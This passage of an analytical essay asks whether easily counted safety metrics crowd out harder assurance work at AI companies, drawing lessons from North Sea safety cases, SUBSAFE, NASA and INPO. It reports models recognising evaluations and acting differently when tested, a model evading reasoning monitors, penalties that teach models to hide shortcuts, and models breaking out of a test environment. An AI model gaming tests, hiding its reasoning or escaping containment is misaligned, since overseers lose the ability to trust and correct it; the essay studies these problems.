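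A low score on a biology test is some reassurance that a model can't help a would-be poisoner. Once a model saturates the test, that reassurance is gone. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the model can help, though, because answering questions is easier than making a weapon. Anthropic writes in the Opus 5 card that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has CB-1 abilities, and assumes that it does. Here the failure of a metric led a company to rely more on safeguards, which is the opposite of what we would expect if countable metrics were displacing harder forms of assurance.

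Very small failure rates are also hard to interpret because they don't measure how serious the failures are. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5 and found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. A rate just below that would still mean almost 100 attempts in every million outputs, and somebody would have to read them to find out what they could have achieved.

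### Tests that models recognize

A driving examiner sits in plain view, and most candidates drive more carefully as a result. AI models increasingly give signs of recognizing tests too, and Anthropic tries to measure how often. An automated investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity during the audit, and a second model scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice it made. These are the shares of audit records that reached 6, as reported by cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*:

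| Model | Share of audit records |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The post's main complaint is that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this recognition changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

A model can look safer in an audit only because it recognizes more tests. Suppose Opus 5.5 misbehaved in 1% of audit records and Mythos 5.2 in 0.9%, and that both behaved perfectly whenever they recognized a test. Opus 5.5 took the situation to be real in 64% of records, so its rate of misbehaviour in those records would be 1/0.64, or about 1.56%. Mythos 5.2 took the situation to be real in 57% of records, so its rate would be 0.9/0.57, or about 1.58%, which is slightly higher than that of Opus 5.5.

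These rates are invented. Even under the extreme assumption of perfect behaviour, the correction is less than a factor of two. It would be much larger if the tools missed most cases of recognition. For example, if a model recognized 90% of its tests, the true rate could be ten times the measured one.

OpenAI has the same problem. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both 6.2 models scored about the same as their predecessor on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz thinks the similar scores suggest OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. His worry is reasonable, but by that reasoning any result short of a large improvement would be bad news.

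### How a penalty can hide the evidence

Training can also make a model's written reasoning unreliable as evidence. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts during a training run, and its reasoning mentions 80 of them. The company then penalizes the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. In the next run, the model still takes 100 shortcuts, but its reasoning mentions only 20. Mentions have fallen by three-quarters, but the number of unmentioned shortcuts has risen from 20 to 80.

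Anyone who judged the second run by what the model wrote would report a great success. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure causal Goodhart. Open discussion of shortcuts had been a useful sign of how often the model took them, but the penalty targeted the discussion rather than the shortcuts themselves.

A company could avoid this by never penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. This rule would preserve the reasoning as evidence by forbidding people to optimize it, much as Inozemtseva and Holmes advised developers to use test coverage to find gaps and not as a target. Without the rule, the company would need a second way to detect shortcuts, because nothing in the written reasoning would prompt it to look for them.

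### Scores that rise with general ability

Some safety tests may mainly measure a model's general ability. To examine this, Ren, Basart and colleagues used a standard statistical method in *Safetywashing* (2024) to combine many models' scores on general ability tests into one capability score per model. They then checked how closely scores on each safety test followed the capability scores.

Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety tests, including popular ones for truthfulness and knowledge of ethics, closely tracked models' general ability. A company could have raised these scores by building a bigger model and then advertised the gain as progress on safety, a practice they call "safetywashing". Other tests did not follow this pattern. More capable models tended to do worse on a test that penalizes hazardous knowledge, for instance, because they had more of it. The paper recommended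 that researchers report how closely any new safety test tracks general ability.

A test with a high correlation can still be useful. If bigger models really do tell fewer falsehoods, their users benefit. But the correlation suggests that safety researchers should work on something else, since the problem is shrinking without them. The study measured scores, not staff or money, so it could show that safetywashing was possible but not that it had drawn anyone away from harder work.

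The models in that study are long out of date, and the cards from 2026 look somewhat better on this point. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a test of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, rather than its abilities. Results on several such tests have worsened as models became more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra was easier to jailbreak. Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5 and did worse in long conversations about surveillance.

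Scores on Anthropic's audit don't simply track ability. Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on various alignment measures, although Anthropic considered it no more capable overall than Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Something other than ability must have raised Opus 5's scores. It could be better training, or training that happened to resemble the audit, which would make the scores less reassuring.

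### The companies' case for their tests

In guidance on evaluations published in November, Anthropic explains that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". It adds that a claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, and acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. Anthropic had already warned in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) that many existing tests were limited as indicators of a model's abilities or safety.

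People who write such guidance do not seem to mistake the measure for the goal, at least when they are writing about measurement. But Choi and colleagues' experiments show that surrogation happens without anyone noticing, and a manager with a launch date is in a different frame of mind from an engineer drafting guidance.

The companies also have practical reasons for relying on repeatable tests. They use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs and what the next round of safety training should work on, and both decisions require comparing one version of a model with another. These comparisons are harder when the tests change. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the GPT-6 Astra card explaining that it had changed some of its alignment tests, and put the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. Anyone comparing Astra with a later model has to check which version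 of the tests each result comes from.

Some shortcuts save work with little downside. OpenAI (2026) generally treated GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computing power for each answer. It ran separate tests where it thought the extra computing power could matter. The approach depends on guessing those cases correctly.

### Whether scores have displaced harder work

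Anthropic's guidance says the scores inform whether a model is ready to release, and OpenAI changed its models' refusals because of one score. But on the most serious questions, such as new biological weapons and catastrophic misalignment, the companies' verdicts depended more on expert judgement, and in one case on four incidents, than on the scores. The scores seem to matter more in what companies tell their customers than in these verdicts.

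It is less clear whether the harder work has shrunk. The Opus 5 card includes a review of the model's training data, studies of its internal workings, and six pages on how far readers should trust the alignment assessment. The six pages on Claude 3.5 could hardly have held all that, so more of this work is documented than in 2024. But page counts don't measure the time spent on the work. The Nimrod's safety case was also a substantial document, and a company can fill a card with the output of automated tests that nobody has thought hard about.

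Uplift trials, one of the harder forms of assurance, compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. They are slow and expensive. Anthropic says it may skip them for models that don't advance the state of the art, because the results are unlikely to change the assessment. That is a good reason to skip any one trial, but over a long series of models, each slightly better than the last, a large change could go untested. Mowshowitz similarly isn't convinced that the graded biology exercise would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

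Even if expert studies had fallen behind, the cause might be Anthropic's release schedule rather than the scores. A short schedule favours the quickest tests, whether or not anyone thinks they are the best. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, leaving gaps of 39 and 21 days. A company can rerun an automated audit in that time far more easily than it can recruit virologists. Outside testers are also short of time. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and used five tasks to test its abilities. METR worked unpaid, gave Anthropic the chance to edit its summary before METR approved the final text, and did not set out to check whether the model had crossed any of the company's thresholds.

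## Staff, spending and testimony at AI companies

AI companies describe the tests they ran in system cards, but they publish few figures on how they divide their staff and money. The best-known figure comes from a promise OpenAI made in 2023.

### The 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. By May 2024 it had dissolved the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team had never received anything close to 20%. Its computing power came from a regular budget that the company reassessed every quarter. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI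 actually spent*. OpenAI has since said that it made the commitment to AI safety work in general, not to that team.

One of Fortune's sources said nobody had ever settled how to calculate the 20%, and described several possible readings:

| Reading of the promise | Due in the first year |
|---|---|
| 20% in each of the four years | 20% |
| 5% a year for four years | 5% |
| Most of it in the fourth year | 1% or 2% |

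A team receiving 1% to 2% was far behind schedule under two of these readings and on schedule under the other, although it was dissolved before the fourth year. The promise also covered only compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total compute then doubled every year, 5% of the 2023 amount would be about 0.6% of the total in the fourth year. The company could therefore have kept the promise while safety's share of its compute shrank.

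The team got less compute than it expected. This would be displacement only if OpenAI had given the missing compute to safety work that was easier to measure, and none of these accounts suggests that it did.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that a new system for monitoring its riskiest AI work adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If the covered work were a tenth of everything OpenAI runs, the system would add 2% to the company's total computing. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

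Two events led to these measures. In July, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 7 August, GPT-6 Astra did so well in internal tests that the company couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. In this case, a countable result helped bring more money to safety. It is unknown whether harder forms of assurance also gained, since monitoring produces plenty of numbers too.

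### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A single week can't show a trend, and safety testing may have been unusually heavy that week because Claude Opus 5 was released four days after it ended.

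According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, a 2026 article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company warned against reading the share as a measure of total effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model. The share is especially uninformative about hard-to-measure work. Twenty people could spend a year looking for holes in safety arguments and hardly affect it, while one large batch of automated tests would raise it. If regulators or customers began to judge companies by this share, it could itself become a metric that displaces assurance.

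The same disclosure covers the monitoring of AI agents inside Anthropic. In August, a system that checks actions before agents carry them out examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about 0.002% of them. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 conversation records a week for further checks. The 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to a person. Human review failed to keep pace with AI output at the software company that He and colleagues studied, but those researchers had earlier figures to compare. Without such figures for Anthropic, it is unclear whether its staff read more or fewer records before the system existed.

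Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it wants outside evaluators to monitor figures like these. Quarterly figures would at least show whether safety's share was rising or falling.

### Counting people and papers

In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) reportedly counted about 373 full-time AI safety staff at four companies, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees, with around 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Such totals depend on whom one includes. An engineer who spends a third of the week on safeguards could count as one person, a third of a person or nobody. The totals also don't show what work these staff do.

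Published papers give some idea. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024:

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
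| Safety evaluations, meaning tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking and honesty (3 each) | 6 |
| Safety by design and removing dangerous knowledge (2 each) | 4 |
| Models made to misbehave on purpose, for study | 1 |
| Risks from AI systems interacting; controlling untrusted models | 0 |

Evaluations made up only 11% of the papers, while interpretability, which has no generally accepted score, made up 24%. One might expect evaluations to rank first if companies favoured whatever produces a score. Delaney and colleagues looked for other incentives: reputation, regulation and whether the research also makes the product more useful. Usefulness fits the highest-ranked categories well. Training on human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique but also makes a chatbot more helpful.

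The researchers expected companies to have little reason to take up three of the neglected topics: safety by design, interacting AI systems, and models made to misbehave. These topics accounted for three of the 80 papers. Safety by design includes attempts to prove mathematically how a system will behave, so it is a good example of difficult work that few were eager to fund. But the list covers only papers published up to mid-2024, and it doesn't separate theory from measurement within a topic. For example, an evaluation paper might report a quick multiple-choice test or a careful analysis of how an attack would unfold.

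A larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), used an AI model to classify 1,178 safety and reliability papers published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Over that period, company research focused increasingly on alignment and on testing before release, while attention to problems in use, such as bias, declined. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine or finance.

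This looks more like displacement, since testing increased as other work declined. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, because companies gain little from publishing research on the harm their products do. The neglected subjects weren't necessarily hard to measure, though. Researchers have plenty of tests for bias, and a company with millions of users can count their complaints. The universities did only slightly better, at 6%, even though they had no product to protect. Their lack of access to companies' data may explain that.

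Counting publications can also give the wrong answer. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a model to classify 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by their titles. The share of safety work rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steeply at Anthropic. Readers soon pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website, which Finke hadn't searched. Another reader objected that companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, so outsiders can't calculate the share that matters. Finke had acknowledged from the start that the connection between publications and actual effort was doubtful.

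### What insiders say

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week in February 2026, warning of the technology's risks.

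These people knew the work from the inside, and Leike's complaint about compute matches what Fortune's sources said. But people who resign in protest are more likely than their colleagues to think something is wrong. Those who stay have salaries, shares and promotions to think about, so their silence isn't good evidence that all is well either. Leike blamed products for the neglect of safety and didn't mention benchmarks or any other safety metric.

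In the most recent dispute, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press article, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

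Korbak said he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he took care to remove sensitive details from anything he shared. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

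Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared and what the policies said. A company has good reasons to protect some details of a break-in, because those details could help the next attacker. It might also benefit from such a policy if an employee had told an investigator something embarrassing.

Nobody on either side claims that a metric was involved, so the dismissals aren't in themselves evidence of displacement, but they are relevant to influence. The researchers feared that what OpenAI said about their departure, inside the company and in public, had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If they are right, the damage would fall mostly on work that is hard to measure, because a safety argument improves only if somebody is willing to point out its flaws, while an automated test runs the same way even if staff are afraid to speak. The departures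 would barely change a headcount, since three people are about 1.5% of the 200 safety staff attributed to OpenAI.

### Competition and haste

A company racing its rivals may neglect all its safety work, whether or not anyone can count the results, so Leike's explanation does not depend on metrics.

Some hiring figures fit this account. Epoch AI analysed job advertisements and found that the share of open roles in sales and related work rose over a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. These figures don't show whether safety roles lost share, and both companies could have been hiring more safety researchers than before.

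Companies face the same choice with compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among customers, safety research and research to make models more capable. Extra compute for safety must come from one of the other two. In one simulation, the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%, and moving compute early from customers to safety research cuts it to 51%. With a starting chance of 25%, it falls to 14%. These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions about how much safety research achieves. The trade-off is realistic, and it would put pressure on the safety budget even at a company that didn't use benchmarks. Because the model treats safety research as a single activity, it can't show which kinds would be cut most.

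Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is legally required to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He takes it to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't build AI that can improve itself. Companies write these documents to attract investors and avoid lawsuits, so the filing is weak evidence of how managers divide a safety budget, though better evidence that they feel competitive pressure.

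OpenAI's pause in August shows that a company can resist this pressure. Mowshowitz quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying at the time that getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum. But OpenAI paused only in response to a break-in at another company and an alarming test result, and Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down.

On the present evidence, competition and haste explain more than metrics do, including the missing compute, the growth in sales jobs and the reasons departing staff gave. Metrics could still displace harder forms of assurance when a company divides whatever safety budget competition leaves.

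### Figures that would settle it

No company seems to have published figures that separate measurable safety work, such as benchmarks and filters, from theory, threat analysis and the review of arguments. Suppose one did, and its safety staff began with 1,000 hours a week split equally between the two. Different causes would leave different patterns:

| What happens | Hours on tests and filters | Hours on threat analysis and argument review |
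|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 500 | 500 |
| Haste cuts all safety work by a fifth | 400 | 400 |
| Haste cuts only the slow work | 500 | 400 |
| A metric draws people away from the slow work | 600 | 400 |

Hours spent on the harder work fall by 100 in the last three rows, so knowing only that they fell would not be enough to identify the cause. Even the full table might not be enough, because a hurried company could move people from slow work to quick tests without caring about the scores. The best evidence would come from a company that gave a metric more weight, for instance by requiring a minimum audit score for release, without changing its release schedule. Researchers could then compare its hours with those of a similar company that hadn't changed its rules.

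Some of the systems needed to collect such data may be coming. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job, with the chip-hours it used and the type of work, and publish a summary. They want to verify a slowdown in AI development, so they focus on separating research that makes models more capable from everything else. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a company were trying to cheat. If that means six percentage points, the error could hide a category as small as safety research was at Anthropic in July.

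Companies would need to add finer categories for safety work and record staff hours too, since reading an argument takes almost no compute. They would also need to record what the work changed, because a team might keep all its 500 hours of threat analysis and never again delay a launch. Companies could detect that loss of influence by listing which release decisions were changed by a test score and which by an analyst's objection.

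## Arrangements that kept hard-to-measure safety work funded in older industries

A safety analyst's objection counts for more when a manager can't simply overrule it. Drug companies and operators of oil platforms, submarines and nuclear plants work under arrangements that require someone to do safety work that is hard to measure. Most of these arrangements began after a disaster, when money for safety was easy to find. A harder test is whether the work continued ten or twenty years later, when budgets had tightened and few managers remembered the accident.

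### Offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, killing 167 people. The government's energy department was then responsible for both oil production and safety, which some people saw as a conflict of interest, according to the news site Energy Voice. The judge Lord Cullen led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations. The government accepted them all, according to *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992). Responsibility for offshore safety moved to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

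Under regulations made in 1992, the operator of each installation must submit a safety case to HSE. The case must show that the company manages safety adequately and has reduced the risk from major accidents to the lowest reasonably practicable level. Since the end of November 1995, it has been illegal to operate an installation without an accepted case.

Operators pay for the safety case and for the regulator's time assessing it, and they can't save money by skipping the assessment. When the rules changed in 2015, 320 installations had to revise their cases, at a total cost of about £43 million. The official *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019) puts the regulator's charges for assessing the revised cases at another £2.6 million, or about £8,000 each.

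The early assessments led to some safety improvements. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that by March 1995 its assessors had raised 13 issues that companies had to resolve before acceptance, and 575 that might prevent acceptance. In a sample of the assessors' notes, almost 45% concerned engineering and 40% concerned the analysis of hazards and risks. Companies responded by, for example, installing or modifying equipment and protecting escape routes better against fire. But Baily (1996), in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, writes that HSE accepted many cases on the basis of improvements that companies had yet to make.

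Researchers at Aberdeen University estimated for HSE that the industry would spend between £1.19 billion and £1.36 billion on complying with the regulations by the end of 1995. That was about half of everything it spent in response to Piper Alpha and Cullen's report, although companies found it hard to separate compliance spending from the rest.

HSE also examined 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough figures to compare risks before and after the planned improvements. Completing the improvements was projected to cut expected deaths from 4 a year to 1.19, with three old platforms accounting for 82% of the reduction. HSE thought other laws, new technology and the companies' own response to the disaster had probably contributed too. Of 21 companies surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and most of the others credited Cullen's report.

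Of 1,102 offshore workers, 72% said the new system's requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident about how companies managed risks. One manager said the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles". Others complained about paperwork, and one drilling company had to write separate cases for rigs of identical design. These opinions show that the system had a good reputation, but not that it prevented accidents.

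### What happened when the oil price fell

The system was first seriously tested in the 1990s, when low oil prices led companies to cut their offshore workforce. Maintenance fell, and the condition of equipment declined. In *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* (2008), Powell, who headed HSE's offshore division, describes what HSE found when it inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007.

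Every one of these installations needed an accepted safety case, which is the company's argument that the platform is safe. SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) reports that plant was in poor physical condition at more than half of them and that inspectors found backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance, about a year's work for 13 people. The companies had kept their safety cases in place but had fallen behind on the maintenance needed for those cases to hold true.

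Powell's explanation resembles the account of Texas City. Many companies' monitoring systems were "overly biased to occupational risk data", with too little attention to early signs of a major accident. Financial analysts' published cost comparisons put steady pressure on managers to spend less, and nobody published equivalent comparisons of risk. This is some of the best evidence of displacement in any industry, because the law required the harder work and managers still gave priority to figures that were easier to compare. However, the evidence is a regulator's judgement after inspections, and lower oil revenue would have put pressure on maintenance budgets even if managers had looked at better data.

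Too little measurement also did harm. Some companies' standards for safety-critical equipment were too vague to test, so managers on shore couldn't tell whether the equipment met them. A testable standard, such as a maximum closing time for an emergency valve, would have been more useful. A safety case can depend on a simple number like this, as long as somebody has worked out why the valve must close that quickly.

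The ten mobile drilling rigs in the programme were in better overall condition than the fixed platforms. Powell suggests several reasons: rigs are smaller and simpler, customers audit them before and during hire, owners can sell them, and a rig that breaks down earns nothing. If the commercial reasons matter, customers who inspect equipment can keep maintenance funded when a regulator's review of documents can't. However, inspectors were worried about the doors and ventilation of the rigs' emergency refuges and the systems that drench fires with water, all of which had been problems on Piper Alpha.

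HSE had a sanction. It warned that companies would face closure or prosecution if they didn't improve, as Oil & Gas Journal's *UK's HSE criticizes North Sea energy structure* reported. A follow-up in 2009 found good progress. Then the backlog of safety-critical maintenance grew again, as industry figures in Offshore Engineer's *Tackling the backlog* show:

| Average backlog per installation | 2009 | 2014 |
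|---|---|---|
| Planned maintenance | 500 hours | 2,200 hours |
| Corrective maintenance | 750 hours | 2,700 hours |
| Deferred maintenance | 700 hours | Nearly 4,000 hours |

Oil cost about $100 a barrel for much of this period, so low prices can't explain the whole problem. Ageing platforms probably explain some of it, since many were running past their planned closure dates.

### Whether the North Sea is safer now

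In 2018 HSE warned the offshore industry that its safety performance was stagnating. According to HSE's *Process safety leadership of offshore operators* (2025), companies responded by adopting a set of principles for their leaders, and inspectors spent almost three years checking how the companies applied them.

OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026), from the industry's trade body, gives 67 releases of oil or gas in 2025, down from 92 in 2024. Most of this 27% fall was in releases reportable only under extra rules from an EU directive, which dropped from 30 to 11. Without them, the total fell by 10%, from 62 to 56. Releases classed as significant fell from 27 to 19, which is more encouraging, though the figures still need validation.

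None of the releases in either year was major. OEUK's *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025) counts 2024 as the fifth year in a row without a major release, so 2025 was the sixth. By the method used earlier for failure-free software, six years without a major release are compatible with a true rate of one every two years. The number of smaller leaks is also an unreliable guide to the risk of a major one. An HSE specialist quoted by Offshore Engineer (2018) said that attention to the condition of equipment had reduced minor and significant leaks but not major ones. Investigators traced some of the major leaks to mistakes during start-up, such as an incorrectly fitted valve.

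HSE was more pessimistic than the trade body. Its minutes of a May 2025 meeting, *Offshore Major Accident Hazard Advisory Committee* (2025), record HSE's view that leak performance was getting worse or at best level. HSE had also found companies failing to report leaks correctly, and it urged them to focus less on the numbers and more on why each leak happened. At the same meeting, a union representative said that crews were not clearing maintenance backlogs and that people were afraid to raise concerns. OEUK reports that backlog hours fell during 2024.

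In 2024 nobody died, but 30% of 477 inspection scores were poor or worse, according to The Chemical Engineer's *HSE highlights ‘inadequate’ offshore isolation practices*. Isolation means sealing off a section of pipe so that people can work on it safely. An HSE inspector quoted in HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) said the problem with isolation was "not the procedures on paper" but that people weren't following them. An assessor would have trouble discovering this by reading a safety case in an office.

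Specialists on both sides of the argument about safety cases accept that the evidence is thin. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that she gave no source for this and that published North Sea data don't support it. But he agrees that few rigorous studies exist, partly because it is hard to show that a document prevented an accident. His concession is more credible than his defence because he helped to develop the safety case system at HSE.

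HSE had similar trouble evaluating independent verification, in which a competent outsider checks an installation's safety-critical equipment. Researchers in a study published by HSE couldn't separate the effect of these checks from that of other changes, so they relied on interviews. The 2019 official review judged safety cases still "fit for purpose", but it too relied mainly on the views of operators, safety representatives and inspectors, some of whom said the documents kept growing and were becoming harder to use. *Safety Cases*, by researchers who work on the method, proposes studying the intermediate steps, meaning what a safety case is supposed to change and whether it does. This would be easier than waiting for enough disasters to draw conclusions from.

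### Engineers who can refuse: submarines and the space shuttle

Powell could only recommend that oil companies give engineers a strong reporting line to the board, but the US Navy gives its engineers that kind of power. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive with 129 people on board. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater. Shipyard workers had tested 145 of the boat's roughly 3,000 brazed joints with ultrasound and found about 14% below standard. At that rate, more than 400 joints on the boat would have been defective. The yard had this result, but the submarine sailed before anyone had tested the remaining joints with ultrasound.

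The Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, later that year. It covers only the parts that keep water out and the systems that help a submarine recover from flooding. Builders must keep "objective quality evidence" for each part, meaning a record of a test, measurement or observation that somebody else can verify. The record can be a number or a description.

The Navy divides control among three parts of its own organization. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, an engineering authority sets the technical requirements and approves any exceptions, and a separate safety office audits the work. A manager who is running late can choose only among options that the engineers have accepted. All three are publicly funded, so their independence comes from separate responsibilities rather than separate ownership. Holmström and Milgrom recommend much the same division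 of work.

The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, Scorpion, in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE certified. This is the best outcome record of any arrangement discussed here, but many of the earlier losses were primitive boats, and better designs and training would have prevented some of them even without SUBSAFE. The Navy also had no comparison fleet operating without the program.

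SUBSAFE's records can also be false. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, admitted falsifying strength and toughness tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. No hull is known to have failed as a result, but the falsification had gone on for about three decades, and audits had missed it for most of that time. Checking that a test certificate exists and shows a passing result tells an auditor little if the person who signed it made up the result.

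Leveson has presented the submarine programme as an alternative to safety cases. Wilkinson objects that one organization runs a small number of similar submarine classes, whereas many companies run oil installations, most of them unique. Detailed technical rules are easier to write for a uniform fleet.

NASA tried to adopt the idea after the shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. Foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which looked at SUBSAFE as a model, recommended an independent engineering authority that would own the technical requirements and decide on every exception. The authority would be funded directly by NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

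NASA created such an authority but soon reorganized it, giving much of the responsibility to senior engineers at its field centres. The authority's limits were clear by June 2006, when managers met to approve the shuttle's second flight since the accident. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" because foam might still come off one part of the fuel tank. The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. The two officials didn't appeal because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight returned safely.

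This was progress compared with Columbia, because the objection reached the top of the agency in writing and Griffin had to explain why he overruled it. But one safe flight doesn't show that he judged the risk correctly, and the engineers could only object to the launch, not block it.

### Peer review that affects the insurance bill

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They realized that an accident at the worst-run plant could close all the others, so each had a reason to pay for inspections of its competitors.

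Members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) fund it through their dues. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other plants spends weeks at each site, watching people work and questioning them. The team can notice things that no indicator records, such as operators who have stopped questioning an odd instrument reading. INPO then summarizes its judgement as a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Chief executives learn one another's grades in private, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

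INPO's grade is a countable metric that depends on expert judgement. A company can't easily raise it without convincing people who run similar reactors, and a finance director who knows nothing about reactors can see what a bad grade costs. INPO is therefore an unusual case in which a countable metric helps keep hard-to-measure safety work funded. The arrangement depends on the reviewers' honesty, and they may hesitate to criticize a plant whose staff will review theirs next year.

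Private pressure has not always been enough. INPO had repeatedly warned the company that ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about how it managed the site. The company made the changes INPO wanted only after the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 because control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the commission's inspectors had caught it.

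Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell from several a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. INPO tracked this figure and urged plants to reduce it, so it partly measures INPO's success on its own terms. The regulator also became stricter after 1979, so its effect is hard to separate from INPO's.

No American power reactor has had a core melt since Three Mile Island. Roughly 100 reactors running for 47 years come to about 4,700 reactor-years. That record is compatible with a true rate as high as one melt in 1,600 reactor-years, or about one every 16 years for a fleet of 100, so it can't show that the risk is as low as the industry would like. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, which may encourage staff to speak frankly but prevents outsiders from checking whether poor grades led to more spending on safety.

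### Approval now, confirmatory trials later

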